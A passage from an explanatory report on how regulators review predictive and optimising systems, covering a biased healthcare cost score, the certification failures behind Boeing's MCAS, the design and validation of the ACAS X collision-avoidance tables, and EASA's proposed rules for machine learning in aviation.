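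Section 1557 is a separate law, and the Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights* argues that Congress meant it to cover discriminatory effects as well. But an agency that has abandoned liability for such effects under one statute seems unlikely to pursue it eagerly under another. Even before the change, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described HHS's enforcement intentions as unclear.

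The European Union's AI Act addresses the actual fault more directly. For systems it classes as high-risk, it provides for scrutiny of assumptions about what the data measure and represent. The maker of such a system would have to justify using spending as a measure of need, whether or not the resulting error differed by race.

### Would an FDA-style review have caught it?

Whether the score passes validation depends on the purpose its maker declares. If the declared purpose is to forecast spending, cost is the right reference standard and the score passes. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, however, the stated goal was to predict complex health needs. Under controls like those the FDA wrote for sepsis software, the maker would have had to give a clinical justification for using cost as the ground truth for need. A reviewer with medical training would probably have asked about patients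 who need care and don't get it. The requirement to report results by demographic group would not have helped on its own, because the cost predictions were accurate for both races.

A 510(k) review would have been less likely to catch the problem. Cost was the industry's standard label, so a new score would have looked much like its predicate. A De Novo review of the first such score would have been more likely to catch it, and would have taken about 11 months if it had taken as long as ImmunoScore's. That delay has to be weighed against the years in which hospitals used a score with the wrong label.

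### The case against such scores, and a defence

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that this problem extends well beyond one product. They use "predictive optimisation" to describe systems that predict people's future outcomes with machine learning and base decisions about those people on the predictions. One example is COMPAS, which courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It has the same kind of label problem, because arrest records depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. Narayanan and Kapoor later used the list of about 50 applications from this research as evidence of slow diffusion.

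Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and set out seven critiques. Two closely match the faults described above: the measured target often differs from the outcome people care about, and good predictions need not lead to good decisions. They conclude that any such application is illegitimate by default unless its developer justifies how it avoids the flaws. Like premarket approval, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, but no regulator enforces it. Their post about the work, *AI cannot predict the future*, offers 27 questions that activists can use to challenge a system and developers can use to check their own.

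They also consider the flaws hard to fix technologically. The cost score is a partial counterexample, because changing the label removed 84% of the measured bias without changing the rest of the model. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label bias is fixable. However, the repair required health data that most auditors don't have and a maker willing to cooperate.

The original score has a reasonable defence. The programme was partly meant to save money, spending is well recorded, and sick people tend to cost more. Black patients were 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those the score identified automatically, so a lottery would have given them fewer places. The American Hospital Association raised a more general concern about regulation in its comments on the proposed rule, asking HHS to ensure that beneficial uses of algorithms would "not be over-deterred".

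This defence justifies having a score better than it justifies training the score on total cost. Care-management programmes don't generally lower overall spending. They work mainly by preventing the crises that put patients in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. An organiser who cared only about money would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs. The patients selected by a model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for patients selected by the total-cost model. The avoidable-cost model also put about 50% more Black patients in the top group.

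## Boeing's MCAS: software that met a faulty requirement

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a function in the flight control computer of Boeing's 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It played a central part in the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

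MCAS followed a fixed rule, written by Boeing's engineers, for when to act and how far to move the tail. It did not learn from data or search for the best action, so it was not an optimiser. It is relevant here because the software met its written requirement, but the requirement was unsafe. Investigators did not blame the MAX crashes on a programming error in MCAS. The care-management score had a similar flaw, since it predicted cost accurately but cost was the wrong thing to predict. Aviation checks requirements in a separate step, so the question is why that step failed.

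### Where the checks can catch a wrong requirement

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. For each function of the aircraft, they ask what would happen if it failed or acted when it shouldn't, and they rate the severity of the result. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much checking the software needs.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
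|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Reduced control or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

Engineers next follow ARP4754, a recommended practice from the engineering body SAE International. They turn what the aircraft must do into requirements for each system, and then for the hardware and software inside it. As they do this, they validate the requirements and the assumptions behind them, such as how quickly a pilot will notice a fault.

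Software assurance comes last, under the standard DO-178C. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the code. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. All this work checks the software against the requirements its programmers received. Programmers who add a requirement must send it to the safety engineers, but nobody at this stage has to judge whether the original requirements suit the aircraft.

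If a tester had fed MCAS the reading from Lion Air's faulty sensor, which was about 20 degrees higher than the other sensor's, the software would have commanded the nose down, as its requirement specified, and the tester would have recorded a pass. Level A testing would have given the same result as Level C. Engineers had to catch the faulty requirement in the hazard assessment or while validating the requirements. A mistake in the hazard assessment is especially serious because it also lowers the standard for the later steps.

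### How MCAS grew

The MAX's larger, more efficient engines fitted under its low wings only if Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In one steep, high-speed test turn, the pilot felt the control column slacken, but certification rules required the force to increase smoothly. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, then chose MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, by up to about 0.6 degrees.

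Flight tests later showed unacceptable behaviour at low speed near a stall, where the wings begin to lose lift. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. The tail has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the old one.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C of its requirements. Boeing had analysed Revision C, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed ones, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to update the analysis.

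Certification took more than four and a half years, from Boeing's application in June 2012 to the FAA's approval in March 2017. That is about five times as long as the FDA spent on the first sepsis device. The length of the process gave little protection because Boeing changed the design after finishing the relevant analysis.

### One sensor and four seconds

MCAS was supposed to respond to a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had a sensor for this on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. The sensor's reading was a proxy for the real angle, and when the sensor failed, the reading stayed high however far the nose dropped. Pilots could reverse the nose-down movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

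Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might act by mistake, and relied on the pilots to deal with it. FAA guidance told test pilots to wait before correcting a fault, often one second to recognise it and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat this as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. For MCAS, the calculation was:

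movement before the pilot responds = 0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds ≈ 1.1 degrees

Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome a movement of that size. But at the same rate MCAS would reach its full 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds, and four seconds was an optimistic estimate of a pilot's reaction time. The reviewers could find no studies to support the FAA's figures, and a NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer to react, even to events they expected. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and what to do about it.

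Boeing had its own warning in 2012, before it enlarged MCAS, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the test. The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, describes how Boeing tested that rating. Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. It did not simulate a failed sensor, so these pilots faced an easier problem than the accident crews did. On the accident flights, the failed sensor also made the captain's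 control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

The "major" rating, which came from an assumption about pilots, also reduced the amount of analysis Boeing had to do. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash by KNKT, Indonesia's investigators, as quoted by AirInsight, notes that the rating did not require a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a dangerous event to everything that could cause it. Such an analysis would very probably have exposed the reliance on a single sensor.

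Accounts differ on whether Boeing tested the full 2.5 degrees of movement in the simulator. Boeing told the NTSB that it had tested false activation up to the maximum movement, and that pilots repeated the assessment after the March 2016 change without altering the rating. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing never tested the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. Boeing had reasoned that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct each before the next, so the accounts do not really conflict on repeated activations.

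Boeing did rate one false activation, in a less common part of the flight envelope, as "hazardous", with a limit of 1 in 10 million. But it counted the small chance of flying in those conditions, 1 in 1,000, towards the target:

allowed chance of the system failure = (1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 in 10,000

Applying the 1 in 1,000 figure made the system's target a thousand times easier to meet. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the figure was meant for choosing flight tests and that using it this way was not standard industry practice.

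Pilots could sometimes stop MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The next crew countered more than 20 activations before they lost control. The Ethiopian crew appear to have cut the power as well, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. Turning the stabiliser by hand gets harder as speed increases, and the flight data suggest that the power was later restored. A procedure existed, as Boeing said, but Boeing wrongly assumed that any trained crew would carry it out almost immediately.

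One of Boeing's own requirements was that MCAS must not have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane", and the House Transportation Committee concluded that MCAS violated it. Boeing's broad aim was therefore sound, and the fault lay in the detailed rule that engineers derived from it. Comparing the two is part of validation under ARP4754. Boeing had agreed to meet that standard's objectives, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found many instances where it had not. For example, Boeing kept its assumptions in separate documents with no clear link to the requirements, so a change to MCAS did not prompt anyone to review them.

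### What Boeing did and what the FAA knew

Most aviation authorities delegate part of their work to manufacturers, who have far more specialists. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that acted for the FAA. The FAA office that supervised it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliners. The FAA initially let the unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and later handed over more. It kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS at first, then delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the unit's members and found that Boeing's procedures discouraged them from taking problems straight to the FAA, though it did not object to delegation itself.

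Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 some employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". The House Transportation Committee found that these employees planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that also moves the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. In March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA if it could remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing also didn't tell the FAA about the ten-second test or about employees' concerns over the single sensor. No rule specifically required it to pass on those concerns.

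Boeing replied that its staff had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system's existence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the most convincing account of how the FAA could be told about MCAS and still not fully understand it. Boeing spread the details across several documents and gave them to separate groups within the FAA, and it never updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed extension. The FAA also received the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and only as a summary.

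At least one FAA group was misled. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials responsible for pilot training. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged.

With better information, FAA engineers would probably have caught MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. Under existing guidance, designers were already supposed to protect against single failures, so the engineers had grounds to object. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that if the engineers had understood MCAS, they would probably have required a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged part of the tail that pilots move with the column.

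Disclosure would have been less likely to expose the problem with the four-second figure, because it came from the FAA's own guidance and reviewers were used to it. The rule for modified aircraft had a similar gap, since it directs reviewers only to the parts that have changed and the parts affected by a change. MCAS relied on the angle-of-attack sensors, but these were the same as on the older 737 and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so the rule gave reviewers no reason to examine how the sensors affected MCAS. On both points, an honest manufacturer and a diligent reviewer could have followed the rules and a dangerous design could still have been approved.

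FAA managers also sometimes overruled engineers who had the facts. At least 18 FAA officials, most of them technical experts, objected that debris from a failed engine could damage the MAX's rudder cable. According to the House Transportation Committee, managers certified the aircraft anyway. The reviewers' belief that an informed FAA would have fixed MCAS is therefore plausible but far from certain.

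### The repair and the 2020 law

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months. FAA (2021) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always overcome it with the column.

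Congress responded to the wider failures with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020.

| Weakness in the MAX review | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Scattered descriptions of an automatic function | Manufacturers must tell the FAA about the design, purpose and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command |
| Boeing's staff judged Boeing's assumptions about pilots | For critical design features, the FAA must validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the safety findings, except for routine tasks |
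| Safety analysis stopped before the final version | The FAA must make manufacturers update the assessment after each significant change |
| The four-second assumption | Those assessments must use realistic pilot response times |

These provisions quite directly address the main faults in the MCAS review. They have also changed what the FAA accepts. In October 2022 it told Boeing that safety assessments for a smaller version of the MAX lacked information about how the company expected people to respond to catastrophic failures. But the law does not specify how long a realistic response takes. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for testing such assumptions. Without good methods, a manufacturer and the FAA could agree on another convenient response time.

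The FAA issued its main new rule on safety assessments in August 2024. The rule defines the more serious severity classes in the regulation itself and states that a single failure must not lead to a catastrophic condition. An official advisory group had recommended such changes in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to speed them up. The rule might not have stopped MCAS, because the ban on single failures covers only conditions rated catastrophic. Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as major, so the ban would have applied only if someone had challenged that rating.

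Another 2024 rule requires companies that both design and build airliners to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers, but supervises it more closely. An expert panel created by the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit that does this work in ways that reduced interference, but that managers could still retaliate against its members, for instance through their pay.

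Experience with the new safety assessment rule is still limited in 2026. An aircraft normally must meet the standards in force when its maker applies, and a major certification takes about five years, so a design submitted when the rule took effect would be ready around 2029. Modified aircraft can also keep some older standards. The 2024 rule kept the test that directs reviewers to changed and affected parts, although the 2020 law had called for a review of modified aircraft as whole systems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had proposed that reviewers also examine the parts that affect a change, which on the MAX would have included the sensors.

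## ACAS X and the rules for machine learning in aircraft

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. A computer worked out its rule, whereas Boeing's engineers wrote the MCAS rule by hand. The designers of ACAS X assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, from a near collision to a needless alert, and an optimiser found the advice with the lowest penalty for millions of situations. These penalties are the optimiser's objective, so badly chosen penalties lead to bad advice however well the optimiser works. But the optimiser runs only during design, and it produces a fixed table that engineers can test before anyone flies with it. Regulators accepted ACAS X without first writing rules for machine learning.

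### The system it replaces

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a last resort for when controllers and pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, projects their paths in a straight line, and tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed if another aircraft would pass too close. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that they don't tell both pilots to climb or both to descend.

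Engineers wrote this logic by hand over many years. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) reports that the logic had come to include rules "whose justification has been lost". Such rules are slow to change. Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

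One of those changes dealt with a weakness that contributed to the collision of two airliners over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, which killed 71 people. One crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's advice to climb. The other crew was descending on TCAS's advice, and the software did not reverse that advice when it became dangerous. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, reports eight similar events in European airspace in the five years after the collision.

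TCAS also gives many unnecessary alerts. More than 80% of the alerts recorded in the United States came during normal operations, and about half came when one aircraft was intentionally passing 500 feet above or below another.

### How the computer fills in the table

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed the new method for the FAA. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes it as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices whose results are partly random.

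The designers first divide all possible encounters into states. A state records variables such as the relative height of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds and the time left before they could collide. The 2014 design used five variables, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and covering their combinations can take up to 10 million states.

The designers then model how the aircraft move. For each state and each piece of advice, the model gives the probability of every state that could come next, because the pilot might respond at once, respond late or carry on as before, and the other aircraft might level off. TCAS assumes that pilots take five seconds to respond to a first alert, much as Boeing assumed four seconds for MCAS. ACAS X instead assigns probabilities to a wide range of delays.

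The designers then assign a very large penalty to a near collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small penalty to an alert. They add further penalties for reversing the advice or telling the pilot to climb faster, and a small reward for ending an alert.

A technique called dynamic programming then finds the cheapest advice for every state. The computer starts at the moment of potential collision, when the cost of each state is obvious, because the aircraft are either at the same height or they aren't. It works backwards from there one step at a time. For each state and each possible action, it calculates:

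expected cost = immediate cost of the action + Σ (probability of each next state × lowest expected cost from that state)

The algorithm stores the action with the lowest penalty and moves back another step. This accounts for every possible sequence of events without listing them all. In 2012 the calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer, and the table filled about 300 megabytes.

Once a second during flight, ACAS X estimates where the other aircraft is. Because the sensors are imprecise, it keeps a set of possible states, each with a weight, and uses the table to find the best advice across them. Engineers can update the system by computing and loading a new table, without changing the code.

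Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it may be optimal to delay the alert until it is clear which will end up higher, because an earlier alert might send the pilot the wrong way.

### How the cost of an alert changes its timing

An example with invented numbers shows why the penalties matter. Suppose the penalty for a near collision is 1,000 points. Another aircraft is approaching, and the system can either tell the pilot to climb now or wait one time step.

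If the system warns now, there is a 0.1% chance of a near collision. If it waits, there is an 80% chance that the other aircraft turns away and the pilot never needs an alert. In the remaining 20% of cases, the system warns late and the chance of a near collision is 3%. The expected penalty for near collisions is therefore 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 point for warning now and 0.2 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 6 points for waiting. The penalty for alerts is added to these figures.

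| Cost of one alert | Warn now | Wait one step | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 + 1 = 6 | (0.2 × 5) + 6 = 7 | Warn now |
| 10 points | 10 + 1 = 11 | (0.2 × 10) + 6 = 8 | Wait |

Over 1,000 such encounters, waiting avoids 800 alerts and causes five more near collisions, so it avoids 160 alerts for each additional near collision. If the penalty for an alert is 5 points, a near collision counts as much as 200 alerts, and waiting gives a higher total penalty than alerting immediately. Raising the penalty for an alert to 10 points reduces that ratio to 100, and waiting then gives the lower total.

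The calculation is correct in both rows, but it doesn't determine which row the designers should use. Setting the penalty for an alert to zero wouldn't solve this either, because pilots who get constant alerts may start to ignore them, and the model's probabilities would then be wrong too.

### Checking the costs against other measures

Holland and colleagues checked the costs by running ACAS X and TCAS through the same simulated encounters and comparing them on separate measures, including the risk of a near collision, the number of alerts, and how often the advice reversed or told pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude. They adjusted the costs wherever ACAS X did worse, then computed a new table. They did this nine times in fifteen months. Comparing the two systems' total costs could not have checked the costs, because an optimiser searches for the lowest total and should win that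 comparison whatever the costs are.

Real near collisions are too rare to use for measuring safety, so the researchers generated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of American radar data. To count alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 encounters that TCAS monitoring had recorded in 21 busy American terminal areas.

The first version was substantially safer than TCAS in simulation and gave fewer alerts, but pilots could hardly have used it because it reversed its advice nearly five times as often. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. It also gave 54% more instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude, which pilots are reluctant to do. The optimiser had worked correctly, but its objective penalised reversals too little. The designers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty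 for any further reversal infinite. By the ninth version, reversals were about two thirds less common than with TCAS and crossings about half as common.

The first three versions of ACAS X gave fewer alerts than TCAS but a greater number of disruptive ones, which make a pilot leave the planned altitude. The designers changed the cost function to fix this, raising the general penalty for an alert and adding a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. Later versions more often advised pilots to level off, which many were already about to do.

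All nine versions beat TCAS on the safety measure, so that measure would not have exposed any of these faults. The designers caught them because they had other measures and because experts examined hundreds of individual encounters and tried the advice in a flight simulator. Once they had noticed a bad pattern, they could define it and have a computer count how often it occurred across all the encounters.

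The FAA also scheduled a flight test for August 2013, with twelve scenarios covering existing and planned air traffic procedures. The plan added tests with multiple threats and with aircraft carrying the old TCAS. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, designers modified the algorithms for ACAS Xu, a later version for drones, after simulations and flight tests.

ACAS X can give poor advice even with well-chosen costs if its model of aircraft motion is wrong. In the 2012 tests, it gave over a third more alerts than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, because the designers had not included such approaches in the model. They addressed this with an optional extension, ACAS Xo, which has its own table for these approaches.

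### How much better than TCAS?

ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X for airliners. EUROCONTROL later tested an updated ACAS Xa for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes simulations equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, based on more than 12 million hours of European radar data.

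| | American simulations, 2013 | European simulations, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested by | The developers | EUROCONTROL |
| Safety gain over TCAS | 59% | 16 to 24%, or about 47% if one pilot ignores the advice |
| Reduction in alerts | 50 or 59% (Holland and colleagues give both figures) | About 60% |

EUROCONTROL found a reduction in alerts similar to the one the developers had reported. When pilots followed the advice, the safety gain was less than half what the developers had found, but EUROCONTROL tested a different version in different airspace, so this doesn't mean that the developers exaggerated. The gain was largest when one pilot did not comply, as at Überlingen, which is where one would expect a model that treats pilots' responses as uncertain to help most.

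TCAS did better in a few situations. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, it was slightly more effective when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. It also told pilots to act in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. In the additional encounters where ACAS Xa gave no advice, the aircraft converged very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found that the lack of advice did not reduce safety. These encounters are closely connected with ACAS Xa's lower alert rate, so this is the trade-off from the invented example on a large scale. EUROCONTROL judged ACAS Xa acceptable for Europe, but recommended monitoring it in service and warning pilots during training that some very close encounters will not trigger an alert.

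### Sixteen years to European approval

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The FAA begins formal research |
| 2018 | The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE publish the equipment standard |
| February 2020 | The FAA's order for ACAS Xa equipment takes effect |
| November 2022 | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) accepts ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS |
| March 2025 | The European Union allows ACAS Xa in its airspace |

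It therefore took nine years to get from research to a standard and sixteen to reach European approval. FlightGlobal dates the FAA's work from 2008, which would make both periods a year longer. The standard was not late, since the FAA had expected it in 2018 (Rosenkrans, 2014, *ACAS X*). New tables took weeks or months to produce, so most of the time went on other work, such as agreeing on requirements, testing the system with different traffic and making it work alongside TCAS.

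Europe took more than two years after ICAO's decision to complete its own procedure. EASA put out a proposal for consultation, *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023), and then issued *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024). The European Commission followed with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025). EUROCONTROL had finished its favourable test report in June 2022, so it is hard to justify the last 33 months by a need for more test evidence.

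ACAS Xa was slow to enter service after the FAA's order took effect. Three and a half years later, nobody had applied for approval of a unit, according to *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a presentation by an FAA official. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL said it was unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, partly because some components still needed approval and manufacturers might not have units to sell. The International Federation of Airworthiness has since described ACAS Xa as already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft as airlines renew their avionics. If that is right, service began recently and most of the fleet has yet to switch. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), by the pilots' union ALPA, reports that American investigators recommended moving new and existing aircraft to ACAS X after the 2025 midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport.

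American rules already allowed ACAS Xa, so they can't be the reason for the lack of applications between 2020 and 2023. At least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS, and airlines did not have to replace a working unit. European law was probably part of the reason. Until March 2025 it required TCAS version 7.1 on large aircraft, so airlines flying to Europe could not rely on ACAS Xa alone, which reduced the market for manufacturers.

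ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, was still in development in January 2026, when the NTSB (2026) reported that it had cut the risk of a near collision by more than half in simulations.

### When a neural network replaces the table

The tables can become very large, especially for drones, which need advice about turning as well as climbing. One solution is to replace the tables with a neural network trained to reproduce their scores. The network needs far less memory but is much harder to approve.

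The FAA classifies missing or incorrect collision advice as hazardous, so software that could cause it without warning the crew must meet Level B of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. They can do this when the advice is stored in a table, because the requirement is to return the stored advice for a given state, a few lines of code look it up, and a tester can compare the result with the table.

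In a neural network, the code only multiplies and adds numbers. The behaviour comes from thousands of weights set during training, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "do not reverse twice". Tests that exercise every line of code are also much less informative, because a handful of encounters might run all the network's code and reveal almost nothing about how it would behave in the millions of others. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, conclude for similar reasons that current aerospace standards don't directly apply to machine learning. They point out that data specify the behaviour, the outputs are uncertain, and engineers can verify only a limited amount by looking inside the model.

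A network that copies a table is unusually easy to check, because engineers can compare its output with the table's correct answer at every stored state. They can't do this for a camera system that looks for runways, since nobody can list every possible picture of a runway. Even for the collision-avoidance network, the comparison doesn't cover positions between the stored states.

### What a proof about a network covers

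Formal verification can cover those gaps. It uses mathematical proof to establish that a statement holds for every input in a range. Suppose a tiny network compares waiting with climbing, where *h* is the height difference in hundreds of feet, from 0 to 4:

cost of waiting − cost of climbing = 3 − *h* + 2 × max(0, *h* − 2)

Engineers want to know whether the network always recommends climbing in this range, which requires the result to be positive throughout. Testing *h* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives positive results but doesn't prove that the result is positive at 2.37. A verifier splits the range at *h* = 2, where the "max" changes. If *h* is at most 2, the formula becomes 3 − *h*, which is at least 1. If *h* is 2 or more, it becomes *h* − 1, which is also at least 1. These two cases cover every height difference in the range, so the result is always positive.

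Each "max" can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2 to the power of 300 cases. Verifiers rule out most combinations early. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a verifier called Reluplex on 45 networks of that size, which approximated an early version of the ACAS Xu tables. They proved, for instance, that the networks they checked would not declare the aircraft clear of conflict when an intruder was close, straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input that made one network break a rule it was expected to follow. Some of their checks ran out of time.

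Such a proof is stronger than any number of tests, but only for the statement it proves. Proving that one answer is sensible doesn't establish that a series of answers will keep two aircraft apart, which also depends on the pilots and sensors. The proof may also assume exact arithmetic, whereas the aircraft's computer rounds its numbers.

The proof also does not test whether the objective is right. If engineers had compressed the first ACAS X table into a network, they could in principle have proved that the network matched the table everywhere, including the ten reversals in 21 seconds.

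### EASA's proposed framework

EASA has gone furthest in writing rules for learned systems. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, sets out the levels the agency uses.

| Level | What the AI does |
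|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Works with a person, and may decide or act under that person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It applies to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers, and to unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in examples without answers. EASA plans to later add reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI.

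Two ideas in EASA's framework serve much of the purpose that requirements serve for ordinary software. The first is the operational design domain, meaning the conditions the maker designed the system to work in. For a camera that helps pilots find the runway, these might be paved runways in daylight with a certain visibility. The operational design domain resembles the intended use of a medical device, but describes the surroundings in more detail.

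Learning assurance is the evidence that the data and the training produced a suitable model. The maker has to explain how it collected, selected and labelled the data, show that the data represent the operational design domain, and test whether the model still works on new data and under disturbances. Aerospace engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA extends this to a W to include steps for the data and the training.

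The framework could help regulators catch some wrong objectives. In supervised learning, the labels are a large part of the objective, and EASA suggests that regulators ask how the maker chose them. It also suggests asking whether the human role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations", a question that Boeing and the FAA failed to pursue for MCAS. These questions are prompts for early discussions, so their value will depend largely on how hard regulators press for answers.

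The proposed methods would cover a network trained to copy an ACAS X table, because that is supervised learning. They would not yet cover a network that learned to avoid collisions through reinforcement learning, even if it solved the same problem with the same costs. The reason for the difference is that engineers can compare the copy with a table they have already checked. EASA similarly says that design tools may not need qualification of their own if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The dynamic-programming software behind ACAS X fits that description fairly well.

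NPA 2025-07 is only a general framework. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this rulemaking, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, covering areas from aircraft design to air traffic control and drones. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is supposed to apply the framework to these areas. It had apparently not appeared by September 2026, because EASA's paper from that month lists the first proposal among its recent work but does not mention the second.

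EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper on 3 June 2026. EASA describes it as a further step in developing the framework and a basis for future rules. The previous issue, from March 2024, covered only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA described it as a set of usable objectives rather than definitive or detailed guidance.

### The industry standard and the FAA

A joint group of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing ARP6983 (ED-324 in EUROCAE's numbering), a standard for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The standard treats the trained model, the ordinary software around it and the hardware as one unit, and connects this unit to the existing safety process. The group is starting with supervised learning in less critical systems. It was still drafting the standard in November 2024, according to Luettig and colleagues, and EASA's 2026 account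 of its own framework doesn't mention a finished version.

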